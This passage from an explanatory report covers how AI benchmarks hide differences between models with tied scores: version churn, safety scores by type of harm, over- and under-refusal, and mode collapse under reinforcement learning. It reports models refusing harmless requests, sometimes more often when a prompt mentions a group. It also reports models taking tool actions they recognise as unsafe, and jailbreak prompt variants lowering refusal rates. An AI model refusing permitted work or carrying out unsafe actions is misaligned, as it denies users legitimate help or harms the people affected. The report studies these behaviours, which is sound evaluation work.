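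Larger changes in the overall score also hid changes in the opposite direction on individual problems. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Omni-MATH but did worse on 6 of the 100 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 but did better on 9 problems. The first upgrade changed results on 23 problems and the second on 24, but results reliably differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on only 15, so the second upgrade must have undone some of the first one's changes.

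On SuperGPQA, the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol came mostly from the easier questions. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points on easy questions, 2.7 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones, for an overall gain of 3.8.

Xu and Wu also drew one answer at random from each model's 50 to see what a single-answer test would have recorded. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 (51%) showed no flip in the single answers, and 18 showed a flip in the wrong direction. Of the 396 flips in the single answers, only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction. Counting flips would have given a fair idea of how much the models had changed, but it would have identified the affected items poorly.

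### A drop that depends on the scoring rule

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. The strict and loose scores come from the same responses.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, whose prompts add constraints that a program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Strict scoring checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks copies without the first line, the last line or certain formatting marks, and accepts the response if any version passes.

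The two rules come from IFEval, an earlier test that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). In one of their examples, the model must end an email with a particular sentence. If it puts that sentence in bold, it fails the strict check because of the formatting marks, although most readers would say it followed the instruction. The loose check removes the marks and accepts the email.

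| Model | Strict score | Loose score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% | 9.0 points |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore tied under one rule and almost four points apart under the other. Xu and Wu conclude that the drop is mainly in exact compliance with the required format. A company whose software reads the responses should use the strict result, because an extra opening line could break its program, though someone reading them in a chat window would hardly notice the difference.

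Loose scoring can also be too generous. Zhou and colleagues point out that a response over a word limit may pass once the program deletes its first line. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's nine-point gap could therefore be real failures that loose scoring passes. Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict scoring, so it is unclear how many of the 13.3% of prompts that regressed in this upgrade would also regress under loose scoring.

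### How far the rates carry over

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change. Before the main study, they took 30 items from each of 11 candidate benchmarks and asked each model every item ten times. They counted the items on which at least one model succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and required these to make up at least 35% of the items sampled from a benchmark.

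| Benchmark | Items with room to change | Used in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (hard) | 21 of 30 | Yes |
| IFBench | 17 of 30 | Yes |
| SuperGPQA | 13 of 30 | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 of 30 | No |
| IFEval | 8 of 30 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 30 | No |

The churn of 12–24% is therefore an estimate for tests that still challenge these models. If churn were proportional to the share of items with room to change, SuperGPQA's 12% would correspond to about 2% on MMLU-Pro. This is only a rough guide, partly because the screening would miss an item that one model always fails and another always passes. Sheng and Lu's results are also consistent with lower churn on easier tests. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 caused negative flips on only 31 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test that Qwen 2.5 had nearly mastered.

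How well a test can detect changes between models depends on the models as well as the questions. MMLU-Pro was close to useless for detecting changes between the GPT models, but almost half of Cacioli's items could show a change for the small Llama models. The 21% and 28% in that study may not hold for larger models on the same test.

Both studies compare versions from one developer, so their rates don't apply directly to tied models from different developers. Neither repeated the comparison with a second set of prompts. The set-up can affect even the direction of a small change. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 in Cacioli's test but 0.6 points lower in Sheng and Lu's, which used a different sample of MMLU-Pro and made the models answer without reasoning first. Both studies also record only whether an answer is right, so they would count a new version as unchanged if its answers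 stayed correct but became less varied.

A user who knows that an update has churn still doesn't know which requests to worry about. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but no single sign worked best across tasks and updates. They also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, choosing the warning sign with hindsight. In three examples, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong.

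Cacioli recommends collecting at least three answers per item instead of one, which takes little extra computation. Three are too few to judge a single uncertain item, because the margin is ±80 points, and Xu and Wu needed 135,000 responses to collect 50 per item from three models. A developer who only wants to know how much changed between two versions of a model can use far fewer answers per item. Suppose each version answers every item twice, and the scores are a₁ and a₂ for the old version and b₁ and b₂ for the new one. The product (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂) then has an expected value of (p_old − p_new)², and its average over many items estimates the mean squared change in the probability of success. Noise in the individual answers doesn't inflate this estimate, so it would be close to zero for two identical models.

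## Safety scores broken down by type of harm

Tests of knowledge and reasoning usually give every wrong answer the same weight. That makes less sense in a safety test, where reproducing song lyrics and explaining how to make a nerve agent may each count as one failure.

### How a safety suite reaches one number

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the four datasets that Stanford's leaderboard averages with HarmBench. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 blatantly harmful requests, AnthropicRedTeam contains prompts people wrote to provoke harmful replies, XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, and BBQ tests for social bias. Each of the five datasets counts for one-fifth of the overall score, whatever its size.

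HarmBench's 56 prompts on chemical and biological harm make up 14% of its items and 2.8% of the overall score. A model that switched from refusing all of them to answering all of them would lose 2.8 points, and modest gains on the bias questions could offset that loss.

Rare failures also make ties more likely. Suppose one model fails 1% of 400 prompts and another fails 2%. The second fails twice as often, but the 95% margin on the one-point gap is about ±1.7 points, so the two are statistically tied.

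The remaining failures often cluster in a few types of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images as well as text. For physical harm, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28 points below its overall average, while for psychological harm it was 17 points above. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower overall rate but was still disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

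In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score, 86.2%, but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Command R had the lowest overall score, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation. Those two category scores appear to be 5 and 10 prompts out of 11, so either could be largely due to chance. A more reliable result is that none of the top six models answered most of the privacy prompts safely, though this shared weakness would not help a buyer choose between them.

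### Testing whether one trait explains the answers

Stewart and colleagues used HELM Safety's published results for 81 models, the newest from November 2025, to test whether refusing harmful requests is a single tendency that models have to different degrees. If it were, two models with the same tendency would have the same chance of refusing any given prompt, and a tie between them would hide only random differences. The leaderboard may not keep up with later models, because its underlying software went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page.

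Four of the datasets measure refusal of harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. Almost every model passed almost every item on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, where average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

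Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with θ. A model whose θ equals b passes half the time. If a is 2, a model one unit above b passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12%. If a is 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%. A program estimates all three from the record of which models passed which items.

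The method can distinguish items that are just hard from items that measure a separate trait. If most models fail the chemistry prompts, those prompts may be difficult. But if some generally strong models fail them while some weak ones pass, one θ per model cannot explain the pattern. A version with several traits gives each model a θ for each trait, so two models can have the same total but different strengths.

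Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the other 20%. They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss is better, and e^(−log-loss) is the typical probability given to the actual outcome. The top row of the table is a baseline calculated from the overall pass rate.

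| Explanation of the responses | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every response has a 67% chance of passing | 0.634 | 53% |
| One trait (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three traits correspond to direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The three-trait version predicted better than the best one-trait version in all five random splits of the data, so HarmBench does not measure a single tendency to refuse. Using one trait still gives about five-sixths of the improvement over the baseline that using three gives. A standard two-parameter version with one trait did far worse, at 0.470, probably because of a fitting problem, since an even simpler one-trait version reached 0.330.

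Models that tie on one trait can still differ on another, especially if the two traits are weakly correlated. The correlation is 0.785 between direct and scenario requests, 0.451 between direct requests and copyright, and 0.603 between scenario requests and copyright. If two traits are roughly normally distributed with correlation r, models that tie on one differ on the other by √(1 − r²) times as much as models chosen at random. Two models that tie on direct requests would therefore differ about 62% as much as a random pair on scenario requests, and about 89% as much on copyright.

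Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs from the other types of harm because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, adding a second trait improved predictions only from 0.293 to 0.278, though the improvement appeared in every split. Someone interested only in dangerous requests therefore loses less by relying on a single score.

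Scoring may also contribute to the separation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of the instructions to a judge model, and the share of HarmBench copyright responses that the judge labelled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points.

A single factor explains less of the variation between models when a benchmark suite covers more kinds of behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation across eight benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 77%. The paper labelled the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so readers can infer little about either from an average of the two.

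### Comparing developers at the same level of ability

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether models from different developers with the same overall refusal ability are equally likely to pass a given item. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability, then compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 datasets in which the developer made no difference. They flagged an item only if its gap exceeded the largest gap in 95% of the simulations.

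Thirteen of the 398 items passed this strict cutoff, but only one passed when the models were instead matched separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests. This is what we would expect if models with the same overall ability had different mixes of the three traits.

Weaker differences remained, however. With an ordinary 5% cutoff for each item, chance alone would flag about 20 items. The actual number was 94 when the models were matched on overall ability and 50 when they were matched by type of request.

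The comparison cannot establish whether the two developers' models really differ in particular areas. It estimates a model's ability on copyright from the same copyright items it then tests for differences between developers, so matching models by ability can hide a real difference. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Flagging an item doesn't explain why the developers' models differ on it.

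### Pairs with close totals

The audit's nearest example of a tie is between developers' average HarmBench scores, 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic. It doesn't name any pairs of tied models. Kaiyom and colleagues reported a clearer case in the leaderboard's early results, where Llama 3 70B scored 64.0% on HarmBench and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.3%. When they used versions of the prompts designed to get past refusals, the scores fell to 48.3% and 28.1%.

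AIR-Bench 2024 offers a larger set of comparisons. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, drew 314 narrow risks from government regulations and company policies, grouped them into 45 categories, and wrote 5,694 prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, list the refusal rates of 20 models on this test, overall and for four broad types of harm. Two pairs near the top have very similar totals:

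| Model | Overall | Self-harm | Hate | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.4% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.9% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Seven pairs of neighbouring models in the overall ranking are no more than one point apart. The models in each pair differ by at least eight points on one or more of the four types of harm, and in four pairs they differ by more than ten points on sexual content. Judging from the published percentages, about 288 prompts cover that topic, which gives a margin of error of about ±7 or 8 points. The true margin is probably wider because many of the prompts are rewordings of one another.

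Yu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, describing refusal rates as broadly similar across the four types of harm and safer models as generally uniform. The data support this view when models' overall refusal rates are far apart. Each of the seven models with the highest overall rates refuses more often than each of the ten with the lowest on all four types. Some of the unevenness is also common to most models, since 15 of the 20 refuse self-harm prompts most often. An official could use the overall score to separate careful models from careless ones, but it is much less informative about two models ranked next to each other.

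The choice of categories also makes the models look more uniform than they are. Llama 3 8B refused at least 79% of the prompts on each of the four types but only 70.9% overall, so it must have refused a much smaller share of prompts in the other categories. Zeng and colleagues found large variation across all 45 categories, and no model refused consistently. Models were least likely to refuse requests for professional advice, automated decisions about people, and political persuasion. But refusing these requests isn't always right, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be too cautious.

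### Weighting failures by exposure and severity

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

The review proposes weighting each failure rate by how often users make that kind of request:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

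The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, the formula gives these results:

| Type of harm | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 115 |

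The paper's main text prints 1.15×10⁻² for violence and 1.2×10⁻³ for sexual content, which makes violence look like the greater exposure. Neither product follows from the refusal rates printed beside it, which would give about 1.5×10⁻³ for violence and 9.0×10⁻³ for sexual content. The mismatch arises because the main table swaps both the refusal rates and the results of the two categories, as the figures in the appendix show.

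Under the same weights, the tied pairs differ in their expected number of failures per 10,000 queries, summed over the four types of harm. Claude 3 Sonnet has 116 and Claude 3 Opus has 200. Llama 3 8B has 137 and GPT-4 Turbo has 234, even though GPT-4 Turbo has the slightly higher overall refusal rate.

These sums depend almost entirely on sexual content, which accounts for 88% of GPT-4 Turbo's total. They also hold only if real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and many are probably milder. Yu and colleagues present the weights as a rough illustration and acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample.

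Exposure also leaves out severity. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports both how often the company's models gave unsafe answers and how harmful those answers were. It found that a new training method shifted unsafe answers towards less severe categories. Two models with the same rate of unsafe answers could therefore differ greatly in how harmful those answers are.

Estimates of total harm can also differ between models for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Yu and colleagues tested replies to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. A public health agency might need that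 estimate, but it wouldn't help a parent choose between the two chatbots.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

A model can fail a safety test by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. A test that combines both kinds of mistake into one score can rate an overcautious model and a permissive one equally. If half the prompts were harmful, a model that refused everything and a model that answered everything would both score 50%.

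Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured the two errors separately in 21 open models. On OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look risky, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe replies to 29.7% of the harmful ones. If h is the share of harmful prompts in a test, the two models make equally many mistakes when

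0.3h + 11.12(1 − h) = 29.71h + 0.26(1 − h),

which gives h = 0.27. On a test with 27% harmful prompts, both models would therefore score 91.8%. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, which agreed closely about refusals of harmless prompts but much less about unsafe replies, so the 29.7% is the less certain figure.

F1 can create the same kind of tie. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses it to combine refusals of harmful and harmless requests in one number. Suppose a test has 300 harmful and 500 harmless requests. A model that refuses 240 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones has an F1 of 0.89. So does a model that refuses all 300 harmful requests and 75 harmless ones. The paper also reports both refusal rates, which would reveal the difference.

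A real tie of this kind appears in Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *BoardSafety*. Their 298 questions describe an operation on a development board, a small circuit board for building electronic prototypes. The model has to decide whether the operation is safe, unsafe or impossible to judge from the information given. In the condition where models saw the manufacturer's limits and had to explain their reasoning in steps, two small models came within four questions of each other:

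| Type of question | Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly within limits | 58 | 15 | 30 |
| Violates a limit | 113 | 95 | 80 |
| Explicitly permitted | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| Close to a limit | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Same operation, different boards | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| Missing information | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 298 | 147 | 151 |

Qwen and Llama have the same total score because Qwen gets 15 more answers right on operations within limits and Llama gets 15 more right on violations. Llama wrongly rejects more safe operations, while Qwen approves more that could damage the board. Both differences are larger than sampling error would explain. Neither model is much use, however, since answering "unsafe" every time would score 144.

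All six tested models did poorly when the description left out the deciding fact, such as the supply voltage, scoring between 0% and 19.5%. Gemma 3 12B had the best overall score, 69.1%, but recognised only 8 of the 41 incomplete descriptions.

Studies disagree on whether models that give fewer unsafe replies usually refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (−0.03). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that models which refused more harmful requests also answered fewer harmless ones, with correlations from −0.67 to −0.77. It covered 134 models and used harmful prompts on which the models differed widely. Al Hasan and Biswas tested fewer models, several of which almost never gave an unsafe reply, so a few unusual models could have a large effect on the correlation. One was Airavata, which refused 40.7% of harmless prompts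 and gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B kept both rates below 1%, which shows that a low rate of one error does not require a high rate of the other.

Unnecessary refusals can also be more common for prompts that mention particular groups of people. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

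### The same facts in a different response format

A model may recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SameFact* with 300 pairs of situations in which a model uses software tools. The situations in each pair have the same task and proposed action but differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe. For example, a policy permits a file upload in one version and prohibits it in the other.

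The test uses three response formats, in which the model judges whether to allow the action, chooses between taking it and stopping, or freely decides what to do next. Sensitivity measures how much the fact changes the model's response, in percentage points. For judgements, it is the rate of blocking unsafe actions minus the rate of blocking safe ones. For the other two formats, it is the rate of taking safe actions minus the rate of taking unsafe ones. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that ignored the fact would score 0.

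| Model | Judgement | Take it or stop | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |

Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek score within two points of each other when they judge an action, but they differ widely when they act. The contrast is greatest on pairs where an explicit rule permits or forbids the action. There, DeepSeek's sensitivity fell from 88.3 as a judge to 5.8 when it chose freely, while Mistral's fell from 86.7 to 78.7. Across all pairs, DeepSeek blocked 53% of the unsafe actions as a judge but took 89% of them when free to act. Qwen and MiniMax score close to each other when they judge and when they choose freely, but 22 points apart when they must either take the action or stop.

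A follow-up experiment showed that small changes in format can matter. When DeepSeek continued its task and could only take the action or stop, its sensitivity was 42.1. When it could also do something else, its sensitivity fell to 9.7, even though the models in the experiment almost never chose that option.

The quality of the pairs is a limitation. Two reviewers checked 120 of them, and both approved 105 on every criterion. Flaws in one in eight pairs could not explain a gap as large as DeepSeek's. But the test records only the model's first response, so it cannot show whether a model would correct itself later in the task.

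### How much a category score depends on the scorer

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of a benchmark's prompts from the effect of its scoring method. They collected 13 open models' answers to the prompts of five benchmarks, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. ForbiddenQuestions' method rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, compared with about 12% of the same answers under JailbreakBench's method.

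Different benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order for some types of harm but not for others. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate and harassment, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Benchmarks may use the same label for different things, and judges often disagree about borderline answers, such as a refusal that goes on to explain the topic. With only 13 models, these correlations are imprecise, but the gap between fraud and privacy is large.

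The choice of benchmark and scoring method most affected models in the middle of the ranking. One model trained for finance moved across nine places, while the safest and least safe models hardly moved. The study of judge instructions likewise found that most reversals were between models of similar safety. A change of scorer is therefore most likely to alter the order of tied models. If two tied models differ on fraud, another benchmark will probably show a similar difference, but a difference on privacy needs checking on a second benchmark.

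## Evidence from reinforcement learning: equal accuracy, narrower answers

Reinforcement learning, a common stage in training language models, often reduces the variety of a model's correct answers without lowering its accuracy.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then answers each prompt several times, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can check whether an answer is correct, and the reward is often 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

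A model trained only to maximise reward could drift into garbled text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a practice called KL regularisation. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Training then tries to maximise

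average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of many acceptable answers. A scoring rule that marks each answer separately cannot detect it, because the hundredth copy of a correct answer gets the same mark as the first.

### What perfect training would produce

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out what a model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That requires R(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, where R(y) is the reward. Rearranging gives

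π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

The odds between two answers are therefore

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

Suppose two essays are equally likely before training and earn rewards of 0.90 and 0.89. With β at 0.001, a commonly used value, the trained model produces the first exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, it produces the first only 1.1 times as often. A weak penalty can therefore make a good answer nearly disappear because its reward is slightly lower than another's.

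*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics is right, but at odds of 22,000 to 1, hardly any user would see the second essay.

When two answers earn the same reward, as all correct answers do under a right-or-wrong check, the exponential term in the formula is 1, so the answers keep their starting odds whatever the value of β. Suppose a model initially gives correct answer X 15% of the time, correct answer Y 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers, X rises to 94% and Y to 6%. The odds are still 15 to 1, so training has made the correct answers neither less varied nor more evenly distributed.

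GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. Most runs settled on "1", which the starting model already preferred. The formula explains why training did not make the two numbers equally likely, but not why the less likely number disappeared or why a few runs apparently settled on "2".

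### How small leads grow during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path that training takes instead of its end point. They considered a simplified model that chooses directly among whole answers and learns only from the average reward. If p_i is the current probability of answer i, and a_i is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

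d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j.

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because the model learns more from answers it gives often. If two correct answers earn the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the rate becomes a × (p_i − p_j). The more common answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other.

For example, if two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, the average reward is 0.4, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6, and the log-odds between them grow at a rate of 0.12. Once the probabilities reach 90% and 9%, the advantage is only 0.01 and the rate is about 0.008. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but with right-or-wrong rewards it slows as accuracy approaches 100%.

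They also trained a model on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. By the end of training, almost all of the model's attempts went to the destination with more paths. A failure to explore cannot explain this, because the model had found both destinations early in training.

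In both accounts, the training objective itself can cause collapse, even with perfect exploration. But for equally rewarded answers, GX-Chen and colleagues' optimum preserves the starting odds, while Sinha and colleagues' equation widens them. A mathematical model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) could reconcile the two. In this model, a very small KL penalty preserves the starting odds among the strategies that survive training, whereas training with no penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Real training also stops after a limited number of steps, so a weak penalty may not have time to undo an early lead, which would fit the experiment with "1" and "2".

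### Measuring variety among correct answers

Measuring mode collapse requires deciding when two correct answers count as different solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark on which a program can make that decision. Its five kinds of problem include graph colouring, reaching a target number by arithmetic, and planning with a limited set of ingredients. For each answer, the program checks whether it is correct and identifies which distinct solution it represents.

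Counting the different correct answers in a sample would mix variety with accuracy, because a model that is right more often has more chances to add to the count. ModeBench instead uses pairwise correct-mode diversity:

D = 1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of the model's correct answers that use solution c. D is the chance that two correct answers, picked at random, use different solutions.

Suppose a graph-colouring problem has six valid colourings, and two models each solve it on 80% of their attempts. Model A uses one colouring for 95% of its correct answers and a second for the other 5%, so its diversity is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05², or 0.095. Model B uses all six equally often, so its diversity is 0.83, but a report of accuracy alone would not show this difference.

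Equal diversity scores can also hide different behaviour. A model that always gives the first colouring and one that always gives the sixth both have a diversity of zero.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on each of the five kinds of problem, repeating each combination five times. Average diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest change was on Python problems. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms it did so on as few as 22.

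This is good evidence that reinforcement learning caused the narrowing, because it compares the same model before and after training. It also supports the account in which leads grow, because if training had preserved the starting odds, the diversity of correct answers would not have changed. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, a stronger KL penalty kept more diversity but reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts.

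Large commercial models give accurate but repetitive answers on the same benchmark. Across the three easiest of its five levels, seven of them were right on 99.1% of questions, with an average diversity of 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters was right on 27.3%, with a diversity of 0.570. A model that spread its correct answers evenly over m solutions would have a diversity of 1 − 1/m, so these values correspond to about 1.3 and 2.3 equally common solutions.

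The two groups of models are not equally accurate, and the diversity comparison slightly favours the small model. Diversity can be calculated only for questions that a model answers correctly several times, so the small model's figure comes from fewer and probably easier questions. The comparison also cannot show that reinforcement learning narrowed the commercial models' answers, because the test did not include those models' starting versions.

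The repetition itself is clear, however. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but used an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions on average, about 500 attempts per problem produced between one and four of those solutions. Different models also tend to settle on different solutions, and combining answers from two independent models covered more solutions than either model alone. Two models with almost perfect scores can therefore consistently give different answers from each other.

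### One attempt and many attempts

Mode collapse can also affect how many problems a model is able to solve. If a model tries the same approach every time, it will keep failing on problems where that approach doesn't work. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is

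1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Here are two models with the same accuracy:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each problem | 50% on every problem | 100% on half, 0% on the rest |
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Problems solved at least 90% of the time | 0% | 50% |

A programmer who can test ten candidate solutions automatically is better off with Model A because of its higher pass@10. Someone who asks once and cannot check the answer gains nothing from that higher score, and may prefer Model B if they know which problems it can solve.

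*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k with large k ignores this kind of reliability. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The table's bottom row is Cover@0.9. On a set of probability problems, several training methods ranked differently under Cover@τ than under either pass@1 or pass@k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem (pass@128). In another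 experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

Accuracy on individual problems explains how both can happen. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved on almost every attempt, but also more that it failed on every attempt. Average accuracy rose because the first change outweighed the second.

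Most of these comparisons are not ties, since training raised accuracy considerably. Two later studies report closer pairs:

| Versions compared | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 5 and after 20 passes through the training data | 37.3% and 37.7% | 75.2% and 70.6% |
| A hybrid of the starting and trained models, and the trained model alone | 27.2% and 28.3% | 72.5% and 66.8% |

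The first pair comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, and the second from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). In both pairs, the two versions score within about one point of each other on a single attempt but differ by around five points when given 256 attempts. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β at 0.001, accuracy hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower, so a weak penalty does not reliably protect variety.

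### Whether training reduces what a model can solve

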